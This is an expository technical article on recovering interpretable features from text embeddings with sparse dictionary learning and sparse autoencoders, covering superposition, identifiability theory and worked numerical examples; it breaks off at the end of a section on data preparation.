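# Sparse dictionary learning on embedding models: recovering readable features from dense vectors

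## Embeddings, features and the idea of a sparse dictionary

Sparse dictionary learning on embedding models is a method for finding out what an embedding contains. An embedding is the vector, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, that an embedding model produces for a whole input such as a sentence, a document or an image. Search engines and recommendation systems compare inputs by comparing these vectors. This works well, but people cannot read the vectors because the individual numbers have no particular meaning. Dictionary learning trains a second, simpler model to rewrite each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction stands for one property that a person can name.

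*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) gives an example from medical search. A sparse model converted the embedding of a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life from 1,024 numbers into a code with at most 64 nonzero entries. These included 0.581 for a unit labelled "quality of life", 0.502 for "kidney stones", 0.255 for "kidney disease" and 0.226 for "pandemic impact". The top-ranked passage had 0.514 for "quality of life" and 0.486 for "kidney stones". A passage that mentioned kidney stones without answering the question had 0.317 and 0.340 for the same units, and ranked sixth. The code therefore gives a reason for the ranking, which the raw embedding does not. However, the label "pandemic impact" fits the question poorly, and how far to trust such labels is a major question in this field.

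### What an embedding model does

Many current embedding models start as language models. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's model computes an embedding. The software first splits the input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then produces one vector per token, and each vector also reflects the surrounding tokens. The model averages these vectors, and a final linear map converts the average into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. To compare two embeddings, a search system usually takes the cosine of the angle between them, $\mathrm{sim}(x,y) = x \cdot y / (\|x\|\|y\|)$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

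Closeness comes to mean something through training on matched pairs, for instance a question and a passage that answers it. The training program embeds a batch of $B$ such pairs and computes for each question $q_i$ the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q_i,\,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\mathrm{sim}(q_i,\,p_j)/\tau}}$$

where $p_i$ is the matching passage, the other $p_j$ belong to other questions, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count. Suppose the batch has three passages, $\tau$ is 0.1, and a question has similarity 0.4 to its own passage and 0.3 and 0.1 to the others. The fraction is then about 0.71 and the loss 0.35. If training raises the first similarity to 0.8, the fraction exceeds 0.99 and the loss falls below 0.01. Over many batches the matched inputs move together and the unmatched ones apart. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models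 in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, treats this contrastive loss as the standard one. There are variations: the makers of *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) first trained their model to copy the embeddings of a teacher model, and switched to the contrastive loss for the last stage.

This way of training also explains why single coordinates are hard to interpret. The loss depends only on the angles between whole vectors, so rotating every embedding by the same rotation changes the coordinates but not the loss. The loss can therefore be the same whether "is about cooking" sits on one coordinate or is spread across five hundred. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe such a space as having a non-privileged basis, and give word embeddings as an example. The argument needs a small correction for some recent models. Shanbhogue and colleagues apply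 the loss to the first 768 and the first 1,536 coordinates as well as to the full vector, so that users can shorten embeddings. This makes the early coordinates special as a block, but rotations within each block still leave the loss unchanged.

### Features, directions and superposition

The usual alternative to coordinates as the unit of analysis is the feature, a property of inputs that the embedding model represents, such as being in French or reporting storm damage. This definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three versions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third but warned against settling on a definition too early.

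What gives the notion its mathematical use is a further assumption, that each feature corresponds to a direction. An embedding $x$ is then approximately a fixed offset plus a sum,

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$$

in which $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length 1, and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature in the input. The best-known evidence comes from embeddings of single words, where the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty were each a direction that one can add or subtract.

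A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that handles text on any subject presumably needs to represent many more features than that. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which one feature produces a false signal for another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) states that two features interfere when the inner product of their directions is not zero. If that product is 0.1, an input that has the first feature at strength 1 also appears to have the second at strength 0.1.

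Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in tiny networks trained on synthetic data to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, in a pentagon. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to text embeddings by analogy, which is reasonable but remains a hypothesis.

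### The sparse autoencoder

Someone who has only the embeddings knows neither the directions nor the strengths, and has to learn both. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that rebuilds its own input. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used on a language model, an encoder produces a vector of activations $f$ and a decoder turns it back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the input:

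$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Each entry of $f$ belongs to one unit of the hidden layer, a latent. Each latent has its own column in $W_d$, a direction of length 1 called its atom, which the decoder adds in proportion to the latent's activation. The atoms together make up the dictionary, and there are usually more of them than the embedding has numbers: between two and nine times as many in the experiments of O'Neill and colleagues. Training adjusts all the weights to lower

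$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activations times a constant $\lambda$, so a latent stays active only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second.

That penalty also pushes activations below their proper values. O'Neill and colleagues, and later Bouchacourt and Brison, instead keep the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero. The number of latents active on an input is its L0, or $k$ when a rule like this one fixes it, and the set of those latents is the input's support. A latent's density is the share of inputs on which it is active. One of O'Neill and colleagues' settings has 16 active latents out of 3,072, which gives an average density of about 0.5%.

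In a made-up example, each embedding has two numbers and there are three latents. Each row of $W_e$ is 2.5 times its latent's atom, every entry of $b_e$ is −1.5, and $b_d$ is zero. A text about cooking has the embedding (1, −0.1), and a text about both cooking and computer memory has (1.6, 0.8), the sum of the first two atoms.

| Latent | Atom | Activation on the cooking text | Activation on the text about both |
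|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (1, 0) | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 |
| Memory allocation in C++ | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.3 − 1.5 = −0.2, so 0 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 |
| Storm damage | (0, −1) | 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25, so 0 | −2 − 1.5 = −3.5, so 0 |
| Rebuilt vector | | (1, 0) | (4, 2) |

The encoder handles the cooking text correctly. The memory latent receives a false signal because its atom overlaps with the cooking atom, but the offset of −1.5 is just large enough to cancel it. One latent is active, the rebuilt vector is (1, 0), the squared error is 0.01, and with $\lambda = 0.05$ the loss is 0.06. On the second text, each of the two features adds to the other's latent, so both activations are 2.5 instead of 1 and the rebuilt vector is 2.5 times its correct length. Different encoder weights could fix this pair, but none could fix every pair, because memory allocation plus storm damage gives (0.6, −0.2),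 the same vector as 0.6 of cooking plus 0.2 of storm damage.

Recovering the features therefore rests on two assumptions about the inputs. The first is sparsity, meaning that each input has only a few of the features the model can represent. For example, a sentence is in one or two languages and mentions a handful of people, although the model may distinguish a hundred languages and thousands of people. The second is non-co-occurrence, meaning that features whose directions overlap rarely appear in the same input. Cooking and memory allocation in C++ can share much of a direction with little confusion, because hardly any text is about both, and one can tell which is present from the rest of the vector and from how strongly each latent responds. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to have overlapping directions, while features that always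 occurred together took perpendicular directions where there was room.

Even where both assumptions hold, a latent is only a candidate for a feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, so a low loss does not prove that the dictionary contains the true directions. Researchers can check whether the inputs on which a latent is most active have something in common, and often they do. The dictionary of 12,288 latents in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes one for sentences that summarise reviews of a song or album, one for places hit hard by a storm, and one for the punk band The Ramones.

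### One vector per document

*Latent Terms* (2026) notes that SAEs in language-model research are usually trained on activations at individual tokens, which are the internal vectors the model computes at each word or piece of a word. Most work on SAEs therefore does not concern embeddings. A document of 200 tokens yields 200 activation vectors at every layer, but only one embedding.

The difference matters first for sparsity. Suppose that each token vector is a sum of features. Averaging is linear, so the embedding contains every feature that occurs at any token. In a 200-token text, a feature present at every token, such as the language of the text, keeps its full strength, while a feature present at a single token is reduced to 1/200 of its strength. This picture is rough, because contrastive training shapes the token vectors so that their average will be useful. It still suggests that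 an embedding of a long document has more features present at once than a token activation does, many of them weak, and that the sparsity assumption fits such embeddings less well.

The amount of data differs too. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors from one layer of a small language model, while O'Neill and colleagues had about 425,000 embeddings, one for each abstract in their collection. Token activations also feed into later layers, so researchers can change a latent and observe the effect on the model's predictions. An embedding is already the output, and is normally just compared with other embeddings. For these reasons, findings about token activations are worth testing on embeddings but can't be assumed to hold for them.

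### From word vectors to text embeddings

The idea of a sparse dictionary is older than the SAE. Neuroscientists and image researchers used sparse coding in the 1990s, and two groups applied it to word embeddings in the mid-2010s. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) turned 300-dimensional word vectors into 3,000-dimensional ones in which 91% of the entries were zero. To test whether the new coordinates were easier to read, they took the four words that ranked highest on a coordinate, added an intruder that ranked low on it, and asked people to spot the intruder. Three judges were right 57% of the time on average with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, where guessing would give 20%. The sparse coordinates were easier to read, but the judges still could not make sense of many of them.

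In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the vector of a word with several meanings is close to an average of the vectors its separate meanings would have had, weighted by how often each meaning occurs. To check this, they merged random pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and trained vectors for them. The cosine similarity between the predicted and trained vectors was about 0.9 with few merged pairs, and it stayed above 0.7 even when merged words made up about 90% of the vocabulary.

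Infinitely many sums give the same vector, so knowing that the vector for "tie" is a sum is not enough to identify its parts. Arora and colleagues addressed this by making all words share one dictionary of about 2,000 atoms, with at most five atoms per word, so the atom for the clothing sense of "tie" also had to work for "trousers" and "blouse". The five atoms for "tie" corresponded to clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and, by mistake, opera singers. When the researchers repeated the procedure from different random starts, a large fraction of the atoms reappeared nearly unchanged. Around 100 atoms seemed meaningless.

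Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, extended this work from words to sentences. Their embeddings came from a network trained to reproduce sentences, not from training on matched pairs. They tried both a dictionary of 2,000 atoms fitted to finished 500-number vectors and a sparse network that keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Some of the resulting coordinates were easy to name, such as one for captions in which something is lying on something else, but others were not. Sparsity also lost information. For example, one sparse network reconstructed a caption about an open box of four cucumbers as one about delicious doughnuts.

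These studies mostly found the sparse code of each input by solving a separate optimisation problem. An SAE instead computes the code in one pass through its encoder, which is less exact but practical for far larger datasets. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly for this scalability and partly because a more powerful search might find features that the language model itself cannot access. Their 2023 results, together with parallel work by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, made SAEs a standard tool for studying language models.

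Studies of text embeddings followed in 2024. In one of the first, O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenAI embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts. Many of the latents corresponded to scientific topics, some broad and some very narrow. Others corresponded to properties other than topic, such as humorous writing or criticism of a scientific theory.

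## What the two assumptions say and why they make recovery possible

To recover features from an embedding is to work out the terms of a sum from its total. Write $a_i$ for the true strength of feature $i$ in an input, as distinct from the activation $f_i$ of a latent, which is only an estimate. With the fixed offset subtracted, an embedding of $n$ numbers is then

$$x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m + \varepsilon$$

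The directions $d_i$ are as before, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise, meaning everything in the embedding that the features don't account for. The list of strengths is the input's code. Under superposition, $m$ is larger than $n$. We start with the problem of finding the code when the dictionary of true directions is already known, which is easier than the problem an SAE faces.

### When a code is unique

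Even if the dictionary is known and there is no noise, the equation has infinitely many solutions. It gives only $n$ equations for $m$ unknowns, so some nonzero lists $v$ satisfy $v_1 d_1 + \dots + v_m d_m = 0$. Adding any such list to a correct code produces another code for the same embedding. With 1,024 numbers per embedding and 10,000 features, these lists form a space of at least 8,976 dimensions, and measuring the embedding more precisely does not make that space smaller.

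Limiting the support can make the code for an embedding unique. Suppose that two different codes, each with at most $k$ nonzero strengths, give the same embedding. Their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and the atoms weighted by those entries add up to zero. The dictionary must then contain a group of at most $2k$ atoms in which one atom is a weighted sum of the others. If it contains no such group, each embedding has at most one code with $k$ or fewer nonzero strengths. Cohen and Gillis (2018) express this condition as $k < \mathrm{spark}/2$ in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, where the spark is the size of the smallest such group.

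Nobody can check every group in a large dictionary, but the overlaps between pairs of atoms give a bound. Let $\mu$, the coherence, be the largest overlap (absolute inner product) between two atoms. In a group of $p$ atoms that add up to zero with some weights, consider the atom with the largest weight. The other atoms have to cancel it, and along its direction each of them contributes at most $\mu$ times that weight, so $(p-1)\mu$ must be at least 1. Every such group therefore has at least $1 + 1/\mu$ atoms, and a code with $k$ nonzeros is unique if

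$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

When the largest overlap is 0.1, the guarantee covers inputs with up to five features. At 0.3 it covers up to two, and at one third or above it covers only one.

This is weak for realistic dictionaries, because the worst pair sets the limit for all inputs. If the directions for "kidney stones" and "kidney disease" overlap by 0.5, the guarantee shrinks to a single active feature even for texts about music. Spreading the atoms out as far as possible would not help much either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give the lower limit on the largest overlap, known as the Welch bound:

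$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}$$

For 10,000 atoms in 1,024 dimensions, the lowest possible coherence is about 0.03, which guarantees a unique code only when at most 17 features are active. The medical-search codes described earlier had up to 64 nonzero entries for embeddings of 1,024 numbers. Coherence could guarantee that such codes are unique only if the dictionary had fewer than 1,100 atoms, so it does not explain whatever success SAEs have on embeddings.

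A stronger guarantee concerns groups of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary $D$ has the restricted isometry property if, for some small $\delta$,

$$(1-\delta)\|a\|^2 \le \|Da\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|a\|^2$$

for every code $a$ with at most a given number of nonzeros. The embedding then has almost the same length as its code, as if the active atoms were perpendicular. When the property holds for $2k$ nonzeros, different codes with $k$ nonzeros give clearly different embeddings, so a little noise changes the recovered code only a little. Random directions have this property with high probability once $n$ exceeds a constant times $k \log(m/k)$. For 64 active features out of 10,000, that expression is about 320 before the constant, so 1,024 dimensions could well be enough. The difficulty is in knowing whether a particular dictionary qualifies. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward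 Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that checking it means checking every combination of $k$ atoms. There is also no reason to expect the features of an embedding model to have random directions, since related features probably have related ones.

An SAE might also fail to find an input's sparse code even when that code is unique, because the guarantees above mostly concern slower methods that search for the best code for each input. Shi and colleagues report that a purely linear readout of every feature needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as $k^2$ if it is to be accurate for all inputs with $k$ active features. The ReLU or $k$-largest rule in an SAE can improve on this, but how much depends on the data. Nelson and colleagues list the simple encoder as one obstacle to reliable codes, separate from any fault in the dictionary.

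### Two explanations of one embedding

A small example shows what the sparsity assumption does and where it depends on the other assumption. Suppose there are three features in two dimensions, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$, and that all strengths are zero or positive, as SAE activations are. The embedding (1, 1) equals $d_1 + d_3$, but it also equals $1.41\,d_2$ and any weighted average of the two, such as $0.5\,d_1 + 0.71\,d_2 + 0.5\,d_3$.

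The sparsest of these codes is $1.41\,d_2$. It also has a lower penalty, because its activations sum to 1.41 rather than 2. The coherence is 0.71, so the guarantee covers codes with one nonzero, and no other such code gives (1, 1). This shows only that the feature is feature 2 if the input has a single feature. If the input actually has features 1 and 3, the sparsest code is wrong even though it reconstructs the input perfectly.

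How often this happens depends on how often features 1 and 3 occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present in 5% of inputs, feature 2 is independent of the others, and the strengths are always 1, 1.41 and 1. The embedding (1, 1) then arises either from feature 2 alone or from features 1 and 3 without feature 2.

| Features 1 and 3 | Inputs with feature 2 alone | Inputs with 1 and 3 but not 2 | Share of (1, 1) embeddings where the sparsest code is wrong |
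|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated, together in 4% of inputs | 4.7% | 3.8% | 45% |
| Independent, together in 0.25% | 4.5% | 0.24% | 5% |
| Rarely together, in 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Never together | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |

In all four rows, an input has 0.15 features on average, so the rows are equally sparse. Sparsity limits how many features an input has, and the differences between the rows come from which features appear together.

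If features are independent, sparsity alone makes co-occurrence rare, since two features each present in 5% of inputs occur together in only 0.25%. Many theorems therefore assume sparse, independent features and make no separate assumption about co-occurrence. Real features are not independent. A text that mentions kidney stones is far more likely than other texts to mention kidney disease, and sparsity does little to keep pairs like this from occurring together. Correlation can also distort the dictionary during training, through absorption and hedging. At the other end of the table, strict exclusion removes the error completely, but it is a strong form of dependence, so theorems about independent features do not cover it.

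When strengths vary, sparsity may not even determine the code. The embedding (1, 0.8) equals both $d_1 + 0.8\,d_3$ and $0.2\,d_1 + 1.13\,d_2$, and each code has two nonzeros. If we know that features 1 and 3 never occur together, we can confidently choose the second. Ruling out that one pair makes every embedding in this example unambiguous. Combinations of features 1 and 2 cover the directions from 0 to 45 degrees, combinations of features 2 and 3 cover those from 45 to 90 degrees, and the two regions meet only along $d_2$ itself, where the codes agree. The code can then be recovered even when two features are active in two dimensions, although the coherence guarantee allowed only one.

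### Restricting the allowed supports

Signal-processing researchers developed this idea under the name of model-based compressive sensing. They list the supports that can occur and require only that the dictionary keep codes with those supports apart. For example, the large coefficients of an image tend to form connected trees, so the list can be limited to supports with that shape. With random directions, the required number of dimensions grows with $k$ plus the logarithm of the number of allowed supports. If most combinations of features never occur, this sum can be far smaller than $k \log(m/k)$.

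Nobody has such a list for embeddings, so Nelson and colleagues propose taking it from the data. Their approximate restricted isometry property applies the inequality above only to groups of atoms active on either of two randomly drawn inputs. A researcher can estimate this for a trained SAE, and Nelson and colleagues report that their learned dictionaries approximately satisfy it.

However, their condition does not relax the requirement on pairs. If one input has feature 1 and another has feature 3, the combined group contains both, so $\delta$ has to be at least as large as the overlap between their directions. A pair with a strong overlap therefore violates the condition even if the two features never occur in the same input. This is because their version of the SAE allows negative strengths. When strengths cannot be negative, such a pair can be harmless, as the two-dimensional example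 shows.

*More algorithms for provable dictionary learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2018) states a version of the requirement that fits the example better. It calls features individually recoverable if the effect of one feature is hard to mistake for the effect of other features in the combinations that usually occur. Feature 2 in the example qualifies only if features 1 and 3 rarely occur together. The paper's theorem still assumes that features are at least pairwise independent. It also assumes that each feature affects a limited set of coordinates with little overlap between the sets, as an object in a picture affects only some pixels. Text embeddings are unlikely to satisfy this second assumption, because training gives individual coordinates no special role.

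### Why training might overlap features that rarely meet

If overlaps between feature directions were random, the non-co-occurrence assumption would hold only by luck. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues suggest why it might hold. These networks compress the feature strengths $a$ to $h = Wa$, reconstruct them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, and are trained to reduce the squared error. Representing one more feature lowers the error on inputs that have it, but adds interference if its direction overlaps with others.

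Without the ReLU, interference always adds error, and representing more features than there are dimensions never gives a net benefit. With the ReLU, the error depends on the input. When only one feature is present and it overlaps negatively with another, the false signal for the other feature is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. A negative offset $b$ can remove a small positive signal in the same way. The errors that the ReLU cannot remove arise mostly when several features are present at once. If features are sparse and independent, such inputs are much rarer than inputs with one feature, so overlap adds little error on average.

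The simplest arrangement is the antipodal pair, in which two features have exactly opposite directions. With $W = [1, -1]$, the network stores both features in the single number $h = a_1 - a_2$. A positive value indicates feature 1, and a negative value indicates feature 2. Shi and colleagues calculate the error when each feature is independently present with probability $p$ and has strength 1. Reconstruction is perfect unless both features are present, in which case $h$ is zero and both appear to be absent. The expected squared error is therefore $2p^2$. Storing only one feature and always reporting the other as absent gives an error of $p$, so the pair is better whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.05$, the pair's error is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for storing one feature. If the two features never occur together, the pair's error is zero however often each occurs.

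Antipodal pairs also show that strict exclusion can sometimes replace sparsity. An embedding of 1,024 numbers could hold 2,048 features as 1,024 pairs of opposite directions, with the pairs perpendicular to one another. If exactly one member of each pair were present in every input, half of all features would be active at once, but the signs along the 1,024 axes would still identify them. This works only up to twice as many features as dimensions, and it fails whenever both members of a pair are present. If their strengths are 1.0 and 0.8, the embedding keeps only the difference of 0.2, and no method can recover the two values. With opposite directions, an atom that never fires for a feature can also still steer it, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found in a setting with known features.

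When Elhage and colleagues trained a network on two pairs of mutually exclusive features in two dimensions, the features in each pair overlapped by taking opposite directions. Features that always occurred together took perpendicular directions instead. In a larger network with two groups of ten co-occurring features and ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly perpendicular and the overlaps fell between the groups, as the non-co-occurrence assumption describes.

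It depends on having enough dimensions, though. When the researchers put three co-occurring pairs into two dimensions, the members of each pair could no longer be perpendicular and ended up side by side, with a strong positive overlap. When features were present more often, the two directions in a pair merged, so the network stored only the sum of the two features. No pair merged while features were present in up to about 5% of inputs. One pair merged at roughly 5% to 15%, and all three at 25% to 50%. Once two features have merged, the embedding no longer contains the difference between them, so no sparse model can separate them. Before that point, overlap between correlated features can help a network reconstruct them, but it also makes a sparse code ambiguous.

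Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same kind of network at a larger scale, with 10,000 independent and equally important features. In the narrower networks, some features got a direction and the rest got almost none. The width at which every feature had a direction grew in proportion to $E \log(m/E)$, where $E$ is the average number of features present, which is the same formula as for recovery from random directions. This suggests that a network wide enough to give every feature a direction also stores the features in a way that sparse methods could in principle decode, at least when the features are independent. When some features are more frequent, they get directions first, so a narrow model may lack the rare ones.

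None of these results comes from an embedding model, and the argument does not apply directly to one. Contrastive training does not train the model to reconstruct the features, and no ReLU is applied between the embedding and the cosine comparison, so a negative overlap lowers the similarity score instead of being set to zero. Contrastive training does push unmatched texts apart, which could also give mutually exclusive features opposite directions, but through a different mechanism.

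*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of overlap, which gives a further reason for doubt. Features can overlap to save space, as marine biology and abstract algebra might share a direction because they rarely occur together. Features can also overlap because they are related, as the days of the week might share a small subspace that represents their order. Training an embedding model to place related texts near each other strongly favors the second kind of overlap. Related topics also tend to occur in the same document, so for embeddings the non-co-occurrence assumption is plausible for unrelated features but doubtful for related ones.

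### When the dictionary is unknown

When the dictionary has to be learned rather than given, the best possible result is the true dictionary with its atoms in arbitrary order and scale. But more than one dictionary can reconstruct the same data perfectly with sparse codes. Cohen and Gillis construct nine vectors in three dimensions that two different three-atom dictionaries both reproduce exactly, using two atoms per vector. In a related example, four, three and two vectors lie on the planes spanned by the three pairs of atoms, and only one dictionary is possible. The vectors in the first example are specially placed, and random ones would almost never allow two dictionaries. Still, the example shows that whether the dictionary is unique depends on which combinations of atoms the data contain, and how often.

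The older uniqueness theorems that Cohen and Gillis review require a great deal of data. One of them assumes that $k$ is below half the spark and that every combination of $k$ atoms occurs in at least $k+1$ inputs. With 10,000 atoms and five active at a time, that requires about $5 \times 10^{18}$ embeddings, while O'Neill and colleagues had 425,000. More data would not help if some features never occur together, because some combinations would still be missing and the theorem would not apply. Rare co-occurrence makes it easier to find a code when the dictionary is known, but these theorems require co-occurrence to guarantee that the dictionary is unique.

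Assuming a random model of the data removes the need to see every combination. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) assume that each feature is present at random, independently of the others, with a strength equally likely to be positive or negative. They prove that about $n \log n$ inputs then determine the dictionary. Each feature's strengths across all inputs form a long row of numbers, most of them zero. A mixture of two such rows is nonzero almost everywhere that either row is. The true rows are therefore the sparsest that can be built from the data, so finding the sparsest rows recovers the features. The argument fails for two features that are always present together, because a mixture of their rows is as sparse as the rows themselves.

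Spielman and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that works with up to about $\sqrt{n}$ active features per input, which is 32 for $n = 1{,}024$. It needs on the order of $n^2 \log^2 n$ inputs, or about 50 million ignoring constant factors. The theorem covers only noiseless data and dictionaries with exactly as many atoms as dimensions. Embeddings in superposition have, by definition, more features than dimensions. They also have noise and correlated features, and a feature's strength, such as "how much this text is about kidney stones", is never negative. The theorem proves that sparsity can identify a dictionary, but its guarantee does not extend to embeddings.

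*Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) comes closer to real data by dropping the independence assumption for most inputs. An adversary can give most inputs any combination of features, and only a small fraction of inputs have randomly chosen sets of features. The dictionary may have more atoms than dimensions. The algorithm recovers it in a reasonable time if all overlaps between atoms are small, feature strengths are symmetric around zero, and each input has at most $\sqrt{n}$ features, up to some further factors. It needs more inputs when the random fraction is smaller.

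The algorithm's central step is a simple test of whether a candidate direction is an atom. It takes the inner product of the candidate with every input and examines the distribution of the results. For a true atom, these values cluster near zero where the feature is absent and near its typical positive and negative strengths where it is present. A wrong candidate gives a different distribution.

The same test also gives a condition that doesn't require the inputs to be random. If the dictionary has the restricted isometry property and every *three* features occur together in at least a small share of inputs, the data determine the dictionary, although finding it may take exponential time. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan also construct a case in which every pair of features occurs together in some input, but the data still allow more than one dictionary.

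Real embeddings fall far short of the condition on triples. In one setting of O'Neill and colleagues, 16 of 3,072 latents are active on each abstract, so each abstract contains 560 triples. At most, 425,000 abstracts contain 238 million different triples, or 5% of the 4.8 billion possible. The weaker requirement of a few inputs with random combinations is more realistic, but ordinary collections of text contain hardly any such inputs. Someone with access to the embedding model could produce them by joining unrelated passages, if the embedding of the joined text is close to a sum of the features of its parts.

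A dictionary can still be recoverable when features exclude each other, because the condition on triples is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if every input had exactly one feature, each embedding would lie along one of the true directions, and the dictionary could be read directly from the data. Recovery fails when a group of features always occurs together in the same proportions, because the data then contain only their sum. Learning a dictionary therefore requires that features sometimes appear apart or in different combinations. This is compatible with the non-co-occurrence assumption, which concerns only pairs whose directions overlap.

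### What the theory of sparse autoencoders adds

The theorems above concern the data or specially designed algorithms, but an SAE minimises a particular loss, and the dictionary with the lowest loss need not give the true strengths. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an SAE without offsets, trained on reconstruction error alone, whose encoder uses the same directions as its decoder. The paper assumes that features are independent and identically distributed, and that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. When the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions give the lowest possible loss, but the recovered strengths can still be wrong.

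In one example from Shi and colleagues, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two are an antipodal pair. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing from the output. In another example, three features with directions at 120 degrees to each other have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. In the extreme case they describe, all three of these features are equally strong and cancel, so the embedding is the same as for an input with no features at all.

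Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery occurs in the limit where features become extremely sparse. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, the solution is also unique apart from the order of the latents. This is because, in the sparse limit, almost every input with any feature has only one, so no other feature can interfere. Embeddings of long documents are about as far from this limit as any data people use SAEs on. The assumption about overlaps is also restrictive. In $n$ dimensions, at most $2n$ directions can avoid positive overlaps with each other, so the maximum for an embedding of 1,024 numbers is 2,048 features. A model with more features must have some positive overlaps, like those in the two-dimensional example above, and the theorem does not cover that case. The analysis does show that an SAE can minimise its loss perfectly and still assign features the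 wrong strengths.

Whether training reaches a good solution is a separate question. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) describe a training method that repeatedly adjusts each latent's offset to control how often the latent is active. They prove that the method recovers all features, even when there are more features than dimensions, if the data are random sparse combinations with non-negative strengths and further technical conditions hold. Non-negative strengths suit embeddings better than the symmetric strengths in the earlier theorems. Chen and colleagues argue that the opposite of a feature's direction would often represent a different or contradictory concept, so it should count as a separate feature. The assumption that features combine at random is less realistic, because the topics in a real document are related. A practical version of the method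 learned more consistent features than a standard $k$-largest SAE, but the experiments used language-model activations, not embeddings.

Nelson and colleagues study agreement between training runs, which lets them avoid the question of true features. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two runs on unlimited data from the same source give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. They prove that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes, because with some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different latents on some inputs. The embedding (1, 0.8) in the earlier example shows how this can happen.

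The agreement result assumes the approximate restricted isometry property, a good enough reconstruction and enough variety in the supports. Enough variety means, among other things, that no two atoms are always active together. Features that never occur together are allowed, as long as their directions barely overlap. These assumptions are milder than independence, and a researcher can estimate from a trained SAE whether they hold for a given embedding model. Passing such a check would show that the codes are stable, but not that they match the embedding model's features, since two runs can agree on a single latent for "kidney stones and kidney disease" when the model represents the two separately.

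## Preparing the embeddings and training the sparse model

The theorems above take the embeddings as given. In practice, a researcher first chooses which texts to embed, and this choice affects how well the sparsity assumption fits.

### What to embed, and how much of it

Splitting documents into sentences or short passages gives sparser data. Suppose that a sentence shares three features with the rest of its document, such as language, style and general subject, and has five features of its own. A document of ten such sentences then has up to 53 features. With 10,000 features in total, the expression $k \log(m/k)$ from the theory of random directions is about 57 for the sentence and 278 for the document. If the unknown constant in front of it were 4, the sentence would need an embedding of about 228 numbers and the document one of about 1,112, so an embedding of 1,024 numbers would be large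 enough only for the sentence.

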